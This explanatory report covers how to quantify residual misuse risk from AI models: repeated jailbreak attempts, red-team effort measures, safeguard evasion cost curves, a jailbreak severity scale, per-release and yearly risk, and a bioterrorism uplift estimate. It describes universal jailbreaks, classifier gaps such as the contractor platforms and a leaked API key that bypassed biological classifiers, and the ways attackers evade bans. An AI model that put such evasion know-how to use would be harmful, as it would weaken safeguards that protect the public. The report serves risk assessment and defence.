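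The Opus 4.5 figures don't fit a power law neatly either. The share of failures fell from 95.3% to 66.4% over the first tenfold increase in attempts, a factor of 0.70, and to 37% over the second, a factor of 0.56. If the second factor held for another tenfold increase, success at 1,000 attempts would be about 79%. This is a rough extrapolation from three points, but it is a better guess than the near-certainty that the formula for independent attempts gives.

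Automated attacks that refine their wording after each refusal also show diminishing returns. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one such attack succeeded 477 times against Fable 5, and 247 of those successes came at the first step. Against Fable 5.1, 364 of its 670 successes came at the first step. If *p* were small and constant, each step would produce roughly the same number of successes. The most effective attack against Fable 5.1 had no repeated steps.

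### What counts as a try

Success in *n* tries is meaningful only if the tries differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that differences can come from the attacker's wording or from randomness in the model and its defences. Without either, 1,000 tries give the same result as one. To check for this, the paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of tries. In its main experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.

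It also estimates success at any smaller number of tries from one large batch. If *k* out of *M* recorded tries succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *n* of them includes a success is:

*1 − C(M − k, n) / C(M, n)*

Here C(*M*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* tries from *M*. The average position of the first success is (*M* + 1)/(*k* + 1), so with 9 successes in 1,000 tries, the first comes at about try 100 on average. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports the median of this figure over the requests that succeeded at least once. This median leaves out the requests that never worked, which would have taken the most effort.

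Repetition also magnifies grading errors. If a grader mistakes 1% of refusals for harmful answers, then 100 refusals in a row have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the researchers checked only for phrases typical of refusals, but 50% when a language model judged the content of the answers and 42% in an informal manual review. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

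### Effort as a unit

Testers can avoid choosing *n* in advance by measuring the hours or money needed to get a working bypass. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute said the time the institute needed to break some models' safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* specifies that timing ends when testers find a universal jailbreak.

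These times need to be reported by domain. Davies says that for one model it took about 5 hours to get answers on biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. A developer who quoted only the 5 hours would be reporting only its best-defended domain. Davies attributes the improvement to investment in safeguards, since a model's general capability was only weakly related to how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097). Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

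Seven hours may be a great improvement and still not stop a determined attacker. It is less than a tenth of the two-week minimum (80 working hours) that Clymer and colleagues set for a misuse attempt. The delay would hardly matter to an attacker as skilled as the institute's testers. The extra hours mainly stop people who lack that skill or give up early, and we can't tell how many attackers would do so from a time measured with experts.

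Clymer and colleagues consider a novice attacker with less than $30,000. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak for the best-defended models would probably cost more than $14,000. That is a lower bound, so it doesn't show that this attacker couldn't afford one. Rewards may do more to keep jailbreaks from the attacker, because Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which is more than the novice could offer. More than 100 people a month have been taking part in the programme. Anthropic looks for signs that such jailbreaks sell for more elsewhere, because the reward would then be a much weaker incentive.

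### The safeguard evasion cost curve

A single time or price covers only the first success. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring a whole curve, which shows how many harmful requests an attacker gets answered for a given amount of time spent evading safeguards. The procedure goes like this:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask along a particular route to harm.
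2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered, in any order and any wording. Graders score how helpful each answer is.
3. The developer plots each red-teamer's total of fulfilled requests against the time spent.
4. The developer adds time for safeguards that it tests separately, such as account bans.
5. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested.

This distinguishes cases that a per-query rate combines. In the invented example, if failures were evenly spread, the curve would climb slowly and steadily, and an attacker would need 24,000 queries on average to get 24 answers. Someone with the 10% bypass would need about 240. Their curve would stay flat while they searched for the bypass and then rise steeply.

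Clymer and colleagues try to make the curve overstate the danger. They want red-teamers to be more skilled than a novice attacker, earn bonuses for success, and have a budget to buy bypasses that others have found. Red-teamers may also answer the easiest requests first, which real attackers usually can't do because they need particular information at each stage. The developer then puts the curve into an uplift model to estimate yearly harm.

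Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the method is weakest for harms that need only a few requests. The risk then depends almost entirely on the time to the first success, which varies a lot between red-teamers, and the developer has little time to react. Biological weapons could be one of these cases if Anthropic's doubt about single-session help is justified.

### Grading the bypass instead of the attacker

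Another approach is to grade each bypass by how bad it is. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score a bypass on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the bypass into a working attack.
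- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain it.

The sum of the scores determines the provisional level, except that a bypass with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the provisional level if it seems too low for the danger, for instance when nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, though Anthropic doesn't specify the ratio.

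A bypass's grade depends partly on what other tools can already do. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a bypass that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The bypass would have been serious then, because no other tool could find the vulnerability. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same output would be CJS-0. A grade can also rise without any change to the model, because a bypass scores 0 for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps it secret and gets the maximum score if it is published.

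A severity level helps a developer decide what to fix first, but it can't replace a probability of success per attacker. The scale doesn't measure how many people have the bypass or would use it, or how likely they are to succeed. Several bypasses at CJS-2 might together be worse than one at CJS-3, but they can't be added up without a ratio between the levels. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak". If "critical" means the same there as in the draft scale, the statement doesn't rule out jailbreaks at CJS-3.

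### Who counts as an attacker

The chance per attacker depends on who counts as an attacker. Suppose that 2,000 casual users also send the invented model 10 disguised harmful queries each and then give up. If the tries are independent, each user has about a 1% chance of getting an answer. Counting these users as attackers would lower the average chance from 63% to 1.6%, although the 20 determined attackers would be as dangerous as before. This is a good reason for a cut-off like the two weeks that Clymer and colleagues use.

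Their cut-off on skill is more debatable. They assume a novice attacker, someone with little or no experience in the relevant field. Anthropic assumes a similar attacker for known biological and chemical weapons, and treats better-resourced teams with expert backing as a separate threat, involving novel weapons. But some of the people who turn up in practice are not novices. In September 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

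Scientists need less help, so five answers might help them more than 24 would help a novice. They also start with a higher chance of success. A per-attacker figure for novices leaves them out, and there is little evidence of how common they are. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers seven areas of harm, including biological misuse, but Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, describes them as atypical, and could choose only from activity it had detected.

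### How bans, learning and sharing change the numbers

Bans reduce *n*. If the invented developer closed an account after 10 harmful queries and an attacker could open only five accounts, *n* would fall from 1,000 to 50, and the chance of at least one answer would fall from 63% to 5%. An attacker with the 10% bypass would still be almost certain to get an answer, but would average five in total and have practically no chance of getting 24. However, the developer has to notice the queries before it can ban anyone, and a good bypass may hide them. Clymer and colleagues treat bans as a delay. During their main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, and each ban they would have received adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

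An attacker who learns during an attempt changes *p*. Suppose an attacker starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance per query, and the first success reveals a bypass that works 10% of the time from then on. The chance of getting 24 answers within 1,000 queries is about 54%, but it would be practically zero if every query kept its independent 1 in 1,000 chance. A test that stopped at the first success would give the same 0.1% in both cases, so developers also need to know whether a successful bypass works again on the next question.

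Fast repairs limit this kind of reuse. Clymer and colleagues combine daily updates with an expert judgement that a novice can use at most three answers a day. If each update worked, one bypass would yield three useful answers, and an attacker who needed 24 would have to find eight bypasses. But an attacker who could save answers for later would ask all 24 questions on the first day. Repairs can also take longer than a day. Anthropic says fixing the bypasses it learned about privately took longer than it had hoped.

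If other people share bypasses, an attacker doesn't have to search for one. Many people look for bypasses without intending to hurt anyone, and if one of them publishes a universal jailbreak, every attacker can use it. The relevant *n* for finding a bypass is then the number of attempts by everyone. Anthropic considers a publicly known universal jailbreak the most likely way for an attacker to get lasting help. It thinks a private purchase is less likely, partly because the seller would have to find buyers who wouldn't report the bypass for the reward.

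Sharing bypasses also makes attackers succeed or fail together. If each of the 20 attackers has a separate 1% chance of having a bypass in a given year, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them does. If instead a bypass becomes public in 1% of years and all 20 use it, the chance per attacker is still 1%, but the chance that at least one has a bypass falls to 1%, and in that year all 20 have it.

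## Stating risk per model release

A per-release figure is the chance that somebody uses a model to cause serious harm while it is available. It covers every attacker in that period, so even a low risk per attacker can add up to a worrying risk per release.

### Why developers decide by release

Before a release, a developer can delay the model, strengthen its safeguards or keep it in-house. Afterwards, attackers may already have the answers they wanted, and a developer who has published a model's weights can't take them back. Formal checks therefore tend to come just before release. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) requires a senior official to review the safeguards before the company deploys a new model, adds an existing one to a new product or offers a new kind of access, such as letting customers train the model further. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing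 the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

Release decisions often depend on what the model can do, which is only part of its residual risk. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked whether the model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to make a novel chemical or biological weapon, and concluded that it could not. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees, but objects that the conclusion may rest on the judgement of fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic did not ask outsiders to check it. It also notes that Anthropic already treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. For those weapons, safety depends on the safeguards, and a capability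 finding doesn't show how likely they are to fail during the release.

Counting by release also leaves out models that only the developer's staff use. Axios reports that Anthropic's staff heavily use an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and generating data, and that the company does not plan to release it. An insider could misuse such a model, or someone could steal it. Anthropic now also reviews models before wide internal use, but thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this review is much shorter and relies mostly on tests of earlier versions.

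### The figure for the invented model

The invented model has 20 determined attackers a year, so 30 use it over 18 months. Each has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, if tries are independent, and for now one answer counts as help. Help raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.09 percentage points:

*30 attackers × 0.63 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.017 extra attacks*

Because attacks are so rare, this also means about a 1.7% chance of at least one extra attack. Without the model, there would be about a 0.3% chance that at least one of the same 30 attackers succeeded. The marginal risk of the release is therefore 1.7%, and the absolute risk is about 2.0%.

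The result depends heavily on how much help an attacker needs. If an attacker needed five answers instead of one, each attacker would have a 0.4% chance of getting help, and the release would add about a 0.01% chance of an attack, roughly 170 times less.

### How long the release lasts

The same model with the same safeguards has a different risk per release if it stays available for a different time:

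| Time available | Determined attackers | Chance of an extra attack |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 | 0.57% |
| 18 months | 30 | 1.7% |
| 3 years | 60 | 3.4% |

A developer who released an equally risky model every six months instead of every eighteen could report a third of the risk per release, although attackers would get just as much help each year. A per-release figure therefore needs to state how long the model is expected to be in use. Downloadable weights have no natural end date, so the developer has to choose a period and state it.

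Attempts may also continue after a release is retired. Someone who starts in its last month can carry on with the next model, and saved answers remain useful after the old model is gone. One workable rule is to assign each attacker to the release they start with and count any harm they cause toward that release, whenever it happens.

Safeguards can change during a release too. Suppose that after six months the invented developer cut the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 disguised harmful queries to 1 in 10,000. The 10 attackers in the first six months would still each have a 63% chance of getting help, but the 20 who came later would each have a 9.5% chance. The risk for the whole release would be 0.74% instead of 1.7%. Loosening the safeguards would raise it. Anthropic has changed its classifiers repeatedly since May 2025, partly to make them harder to bypass and partly to cut costs, so estimating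 the risk on release day partly means predicting how Anthropic will change them later.

### Which users and products the safeguards cover

Ziosi and colleagues explain that, under risk management standards, an organisation should define a system's boundaries, operating conditions and likely users before assessing the risk. This is difficult for a widely used model because one release may reach people through an app, an API, several cloud providers and special arrangements for large customers.

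Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google clouds to check that its classifiers block the same content on each. Some users are exempt from these classifiers, including people with US security clearances who use a government version of Claude on secret networks. Anthropic limits their number only by its capacity to serve them. Separate risk estimates for such groups would be more informative than one average, because their safeguards and vetting differ from the public's.

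Tests like these can't find a gap in a product the developer forgot to list. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors provide human feedback on its models. The Next Web, citing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, says about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledges that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for.

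How serious this looks depends on the exposure it is measured against. Over eleven months, 133 million exchanges would be about 0.04% of the invented model's traffic, so they would barely change a failure rate averaged over all traffic. But for the contractors, the classifiers were absent the whole time.

The number of attackers among the contractors matters more than either figure. If 20 attackers a year were spread evenly over a billion users, a group of 50,000 would contain an attacker about once every thousand years. But attackers have a reason to look for gaps, and Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer.

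Such gaps raise risk most when a developer's other safeguards are good. In the invented example, giving one of the 30 attackers unrestricted access would raise the expected number who get help only from 19.0 to 19.3. If each attacker had a 1% chance of getting help, the same gap would more than quadruple the expected number, from 0.3 to 1.3.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the gap. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

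That is fairly reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming. Misuse by an attacker hired as a red-teamer could have been hidden among those transcripts, and finding nothing concerning in a sample of 30 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 34 concerning transcripts among the 378. The search would also have missed anything that Sonnet 5 failed to mark.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But short conversations can add up to sustained help, and the contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", because its original assessment had not considered the feedback platforms.

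It also thinks the discovery makes other, similar gaps more likely. Thezvi agrees that this is the main concern, and suspects that people who claim to have beaten the classifiers may often have avoided them instead. In another incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key that gave access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the classifiers that block biological queries. A release estimate based only on red-teaming the public product would miss both incidents.

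### When attackers succeed together

Attackers who all depend on one bypass succeed or fail together. The table compares this case with the opposite extreme, in which each attacker has to find their own bypass. Both cases assume a release with 30 attackers and the gain of 0.09 percentage points from the example.

| | Each attacker has a separate 1% chance of a bypass | A 1% chance of one public bypass that all 30 use |
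|---|---|---|
| Expected number who get help | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that at least one gets help | 26% | 1% |
| Number who get help when anyone does | Usually 1 | 30 |
| Chance of at least one extra attack | 0.027% | 0.027% |
| Chance of two or more extra attacks | About 3.5 in 100 million | About 3.5 in a million |

A developer could truthfully report 26% or 1% for the same expected number of helped attackers. The chance of an extra attack is almost identical in both cases because success is rare even with help. Even if all 30 attackers get help, the chance that it leads to an attack is only 2.7%. The difference would matter much more if help made success likely. If help raised each attacker's chance of success by 50 percentage points, the chance of at least one extra attack would be 14% with separate bypasses and 1% with a shared one.

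In this example, shared failure also makes several attacks at once about 100 times more likely. This increase doesn't show up in an average number of deaths, but it could matter a great deal to hospitals or emergency services that can cope with only one attack at a time.

A clean record is weaker evidence of low risk when releases share failures. Suppose a developer could tell after each release whether any attacker had got help. With separate bypasses, ten releases in a row without a case would happen only 5% of the time, so that record would suggest that the true risk was lower than assumed. The same record would happen 90% of the time with a shared bypass, so it would say very little about whether the risk was lower.

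Real safeguards are probably somewhere between these extremes. Anthropic finds that many bypasses exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one may also stop others that nobody has reported. Different releases may also share weaknesses. In February 2026, Anthropic had four models with its stronger protections available at once, and a single bypass of their classifiers might have worked on all four. Adding up separate estimates for the four models would give the right expected number of failures but overstate the chance of at least one.

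### The share of time exposed

A developer can estimate the share of days on which a public bypass is available. In 2025, Anthropic expected that on at most 1 day in every 5 to 10, someone could readily find a highly effective universal jailbreak by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak". Over the 18 months of the invented release, that would be up to 55 days at 1 in 10, or up to 110 days at 1 in 5.

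If the periods don't overlap, the share depends on two things:

*share of days exposed = new public bypasses per day × average days until each is fixed*

If a new public bypass appears every 100 days and each repair takes 10 days, the model is exposed on 1 day in 10. A single bypass during the whole 18 months gives the same share if its repair takes 55 days. An attacker who needs weeks of continuous help would much prefer the single long period, so the share of days exposed isn't enough without the length of the longest exposed period.

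Anthropic's 2025 estimate relied on fast repairs. The company expected to handle many bypasses by adjusting its classifiers, often within 1 to 10 days, while deeper problems might take weeks or months. It had tested the quick method on about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by generating variations on the earlier half of the attacks and training a new classifier on them. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the classifier took under an hour and evaluating it took one or two more, although deployment could add days. The classifier also blocked more harmless content on some tests, with false positives on one set of difficult biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%.

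When Anthropic reviewed the estimate in February 2026, new public bypasses seemed rarer than expected, with none known in six months or more. Repairs were slower than expected, and Anthropic was still working on the most recent bypass it had learned about privately.

Even if Anthropic would have noticed every public bypass, six months without one isn't enough to establish how often they occur. If bypasses appear at random, finding none in that time is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of up to three every six months. Three would mean exposure on about 1 day in 6 if each repair took 10 days, which is within Anthropic's original range, and about half the time if each took 30 days. Anthropic may well be right that such bypasses are rare, but their rarity matters more if repairs are slow.

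Private bypasses are harder to count. Anthropic's outside investigators found no universal jailbreaks for sale or exchange in private forums, but the company says they may have failed to get into the right ones. Thezvi concludes from the August 2026 report that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new bypasses than Anthropic's other sources. The number of bypasses Anthropic knows about therefore depends partly on how much time the institute spends looking.

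Classifier failures also add to the time a model spends without protection. Anthropic treats an outage in which the model answers harmful queries as somewhat like a period with a public universal jailbreak, but worse. By that standard, the contractor gap counts as eleven months of exposure for 50,000 people. A one-day public bypass would be far shorter but open to everyone, so a report that gives the share of time without protection should also say who had access during it.

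### How much a second model adds

A release usually joins other models that attackers can already use. Suppose a second company releases a model with the same capabilities and equally good safeguards. The same 30 attackers try it as well, with another 1,000 queries each, and the two models fail independently. An attacker now gets no help only if both models refuse every time:

*chance of help from at least one model = 1 − 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 86%*

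The first model raises an attacker's chance of getting help from 0% to 63%, and the second raises it from 63% to 86%. The second adds about 37% as much as the first because 37% of attackers still need help when they reach it. In the example, the second model adds about 0.6 percentage points to the chance of an attack, and both models together add about 2.3 percentage points.

The two companies can describe their shares of this risk in different ways:

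| How the companies count | First model | Second model | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each as if the other model did not exist | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| In order of release | 1.7% | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| Each as an addition to the other | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

Only the middle row adds up to the true total. In the last row, each company correctly states how much risk would disappear if it alone withdrew its model, but more than 40% of the total risk is missing from both figures.

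These results depend on what attackers do. If they had time for only 1,000 queries in total and split them between the models, their chance of getting help would stay at 63%, so the second release would add no risk. It would also add no risk if the same bypasses always worked on both models.

If a more capable second model raised an attacker's chance of success to 0.5% instead of 0.1%, it would add nearly five times as much risk as the first model did, because even attackers who already had help would gain from better help.

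### Whether to judge a release by its marginal risk

Developers use several baselines for marginal risk. In 2025, Anthropic measured the harm its models added beyond what attackers could do with the kinds of tools available in 2023. By February 2026, it was using "marginal" to mean the risk beyond what other developers' systems already posed. If other developers had released similar models since 2023, a new release could have a large marginal risk by the older standard and a small one by the newer.

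Anthropic also defines absolute risk in an unusual way, as the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices similar to its own. The actual total can differ greatly from this, and could be much higher if competitors are less careful. In February, Anthropic rated its risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" by both measures.

Marginal risk is useful because it measures what a release decision can change. If the second company in the example withholds its model, the chance of an attack falls by 0.6 percentage points, not 1.7, and users lose the model's benefits. Weighing those benefits against 1.7% would mean blaming the company for attacks that the first model would have made possible anyway. It might also lead a regulator to focus on the tenth similar release when a much weaker safeguard elsewhere mattered more.

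But if every company reasons this way, together they can create a large risk while each reports a tiny one. Suppose ten equally capable and equally guarded models are available, and attackers send 1,000 queries to each. Together the models add about a 2.7% chance of an attack. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds only about 2 in a million, because without it nearly every attacker would have got help from one of the other nine. Koessler and colleagues' warning about companies that excuse their own recklessness by pointing to competitors applies fully here.

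If even one competitor's equally capable model answers everything, a careful company's release adds no risk, with or without safeguards. Safeguards differ widely in practice, as FAR.AI's $58 universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 showed. But an attacker may want the better-defended model if it is more capable, so a comparison of the two models has to include both capability and safeguards.

The release can also change the baseline. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that other companies train models on its models' outputs, that its research spreads and that its successes attract investment. A model trained on those outputs may have the original's dangerous capabilities without its safeguards. Subtracting the risk from competitors' models would then hide some of the harm the release caused.

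Publishing both the added and the absolute risk helps with some of these problems. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes a policy under which Anthropic's risk reports should be candid about absolute risk even when a model adds little to the risk others already pose. Under such a policy, the second company in the example would report both the 0.6% that its release adds and the 2.3% from both models, and would name the competing model in the baseline.

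## Stating risk per year, as a probability and as expected deaths

A yearly figure covers every attempt in a year, so it doesn't depend on how long a model stays available. It can be either the probability of an attack or the expected number of deaths. Expected deaths make the risk easier to compare with other dangers, but calculating them also requires an estimate of the harm per attack.

### The invented model over a year

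The yearly figure for the invented model uses the same chance of getting help and the same uplift as the figure for the release, but it counts 20 attackers instead of 30:

*20 attackers × 0.63 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.011 extra attacks a year*

The chance of an extra attack is about 1.1% a year, which matches the 1.7% for the 18-month release. At 100,000 deaths per attack, that is about 1,140 expected extra deaths a year. Without the model, each attacker would have a 0.01% chance of success.

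| | Chance of an attack per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, without the model | 0.2% | 200 |
| Added by the model, if failures are spread evenly | 1.1% | 1,140 |
| Added by the model, if 1% of attackers hold a bypass | 0.018% | 18 |

The bypass in the last row works on 10% of its holders' queries, and attackers without it get no answers. Averaged over all attackers, the model therefore answers 1 in 1,000 disguised harmful queries in each of the last two rows, but the expected deaths differ by a factor of 63.

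### Converting a yearly rate into a chance over several years

If attacks arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is:

*1 − e^(−λt)*

Including the baseline, the invented rate is 1.34% a year. Over ten years the formula gives 12.5%, close to the 13.4% from multiplying by ten. Over a century it gives 74%, while multiplication gives an impossible 134%. A probability *P* over *t* years converts to a yearly rate of λ = −ln(1 − *P*)/*t*, so a 10% chance over a decade is about 1.05% a year.

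The formula assumes a constant rate. If the rate changes as models and safeguards change, λ*t* becomes the sum of the yearly rates.

It also assumes that we know the rate. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that the true rate is 10% a year and a 90% chance that it is zero. The average rate is 1% a year, but the chance of an attack within ten years is 6.3%, compared with 9.5% if the rate were definitely 1%. The expected number of attacks is the same in both cases, but when the rate is uncertain, more of the expected attacks fall in decades with several attacks. Ten years without an attack would lower the probability of the higher rate from 10% to about 4%.

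### The uplift model

The invented calculation treats help as something an attacker either gets or doesn't get. The uplift model that Clymer and colleagues propose uses time instead, because safeguards often slow attackers down without stopping them. The AI Security Institute presents it as the link between red-teaming results and an overall estimate of risk. It has these inputs:

- *a*, the expected number of attempts per year.
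- *D*, the expected damage per successful attempt, for example in deaths.
- *f(t)*, the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to invest.
- *p(t)*, the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker invests time *t*. There is one such curve for no model (*p_none*), one for the model without safeguards (*p_pre*) and one for the model with safeguards (*p_post*).
- *Q*, the number of harmful requests per day that an attacker would make of a model without safeguards.
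- *E(r)*, the time it takes to evade the safeguards for *r* requests, which comes from the safeguard evasion cost curve.

Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the time invested and the curve for no model. They use tests of the model's capabilities to estimate *p_pre* and *Q*. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Calculate the yearly risk without the model. This is attempts per year, times damage per success, times the chance of success averaged over how long attackers keep going: *R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt*.
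2. Find the success curve for the safeguarded model by adding the time spent on evasion: *p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)*. An attacker reaches the same chance of success as with an unsafeguarded model, but later.
3. Calculate the yearly risk with the safeguarded model: *R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt*. Because *E(r)* varies between attackers, this step also has to average over that variation.
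4. Subtract to get the added risk: *U = R(post) − R(none)*.

Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and would make two requests a day. Without safeguards, getting them takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards for all 60 requests adds 45 days, the attacker finishes on day 75. How much the safeguards reduce risk depends on how many attackers would still be trying by then.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that the number of people who persevere roughly halves each time the required effort doubles. At that rate, 40% of the attackers who would last 30 days would also last 75. The estimate relies on a few case studies, data on terrorists who mostly used guns and explosives, and a survey whose respondents expected would-be bioterrorists to give up somewhat sooner. As a sanity check, Righetti also looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's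 resolutions and gym memberships.

### An error in the printed equations

The paper's equation for the risk without a model contains *p_pre*, the curve for a model without safeguards. This is evidently a slip, because Clymer and colleagues define *p_none* for this case but never use it. The equation in step 1 above corrects the slip.

The printed equation can never give an answer above zero, because it subtracts the risk of releasing the model without safeguards, and safeguards can only delay an attacker in this risk model. In the invented example, the release would lead to 2,000 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 1,340 with them, so the printed equation would imply that the release saves about 660 lives a year. The corrected equation gives 1,340 − 200 = 1,140 added deaths a year.

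### What the uplift model assumes

Clymer and colleagues describe this as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and list six assumptions. They accept that some are false, but think a developer can choose inputs that make all six tend to overstate the risk.

1. Attackers succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
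3. Attempts are independent of each other.
4. The model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
5. Attackers ask a safeguarded model for the same things, in the same order, as they would ask an unsafeguarded one.
6. Attackers aim for a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from more.

If a helpful AI model leads more people to attempt attacks, the number of attempts isn't fixed, and a developer who used today's number would understate the risk. The risk model also assumes the same damage per successful attack whether or not attackers have AI, so it omits any extra damage AI helps them do. The independence assumption matters less here, because a shared bypass doesn't change the expected number of attacks.

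Because attempts take time, the yearly rate lags behind changes in the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulated a release with example settings, and the rate of harm climbed for many months before levelling off. When a universal jailbreak then appeared, the rate took three months to cross the developer's limit. They conclude that a one-month deadline for repairs would be short enough in that case, but not if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. Because of the lag, a low rate of harm in the first few months after a release is also weak evidence about the later rate.

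### A published estimate for bioterrorism

Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, estimates the yearly chance that an individual or a group of up to five deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti multiplies six parameters, with separate values for people with a laboratory biology PhD, people with a STEM bachelor's degree, and everyone else.

An arrow in the table shows how a value changes if future AI passes two tests. In a controlled trial, the AI would have to enable an extra 10% of STEM graduates to make a virus about as complex as influenza. It would also have to help them write attack plans that a panel of judges rates satisfactory.

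| Parameter | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would also succeed in practice | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
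| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Righetti's tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the discussion of the results treats it as a success rate, which better fits the reported total of capable people. The report's summary also gives 33% where the results tables give 26%.

Each parameter has a central value and a range. Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, drawing values from those ranges. The brackets below show 90% credible intervals, which are meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value.

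| | Baseline | With AI that passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus and succeed in practice | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers' chance of an epidemic per year | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
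| Reviewers' expected deaths per year | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. If we multiply the central values, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk and about a fifth of the risk with AI.

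The estimate also depends a good deal on the assumption that AI would double the share of non-PhDs who try. Without the doubling, the central values give about 0.7% a year instead of 1.1%. One reviewer considered raising these numbers but decided that was too speculative. Righetti's tests show that the parameters interact strongly. Raising STEM graduates' laboratory success to about 10%, with nothing else changed, leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. If, in addition, one in a million of them tried each year, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year.

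The same inputs imply that two or three people a year would attempt an attack in the baseline, and about five with AI. Dividing the yearly chances of an epidemic by these numbers gives a chance per attacker of roughly 1 in 1,800 in the baseline and 1 in 500 with AI. This assumes that capable people are no more likely to try than others in their group.

The AI figures all assume no further safeguards, so they are a starting point for estimating residual risk. If safeguards let only one attacker in ten get help, the 12,000 added deaths would fall to about 1,200, or slightly more if the hope of getting help still led extra people to try. The figures also cover AI in general, not one developer's release. If AI could also help identify more dangerous viruses, Righetti's estimate rises to 1.3% a year and 52,000 deaths.

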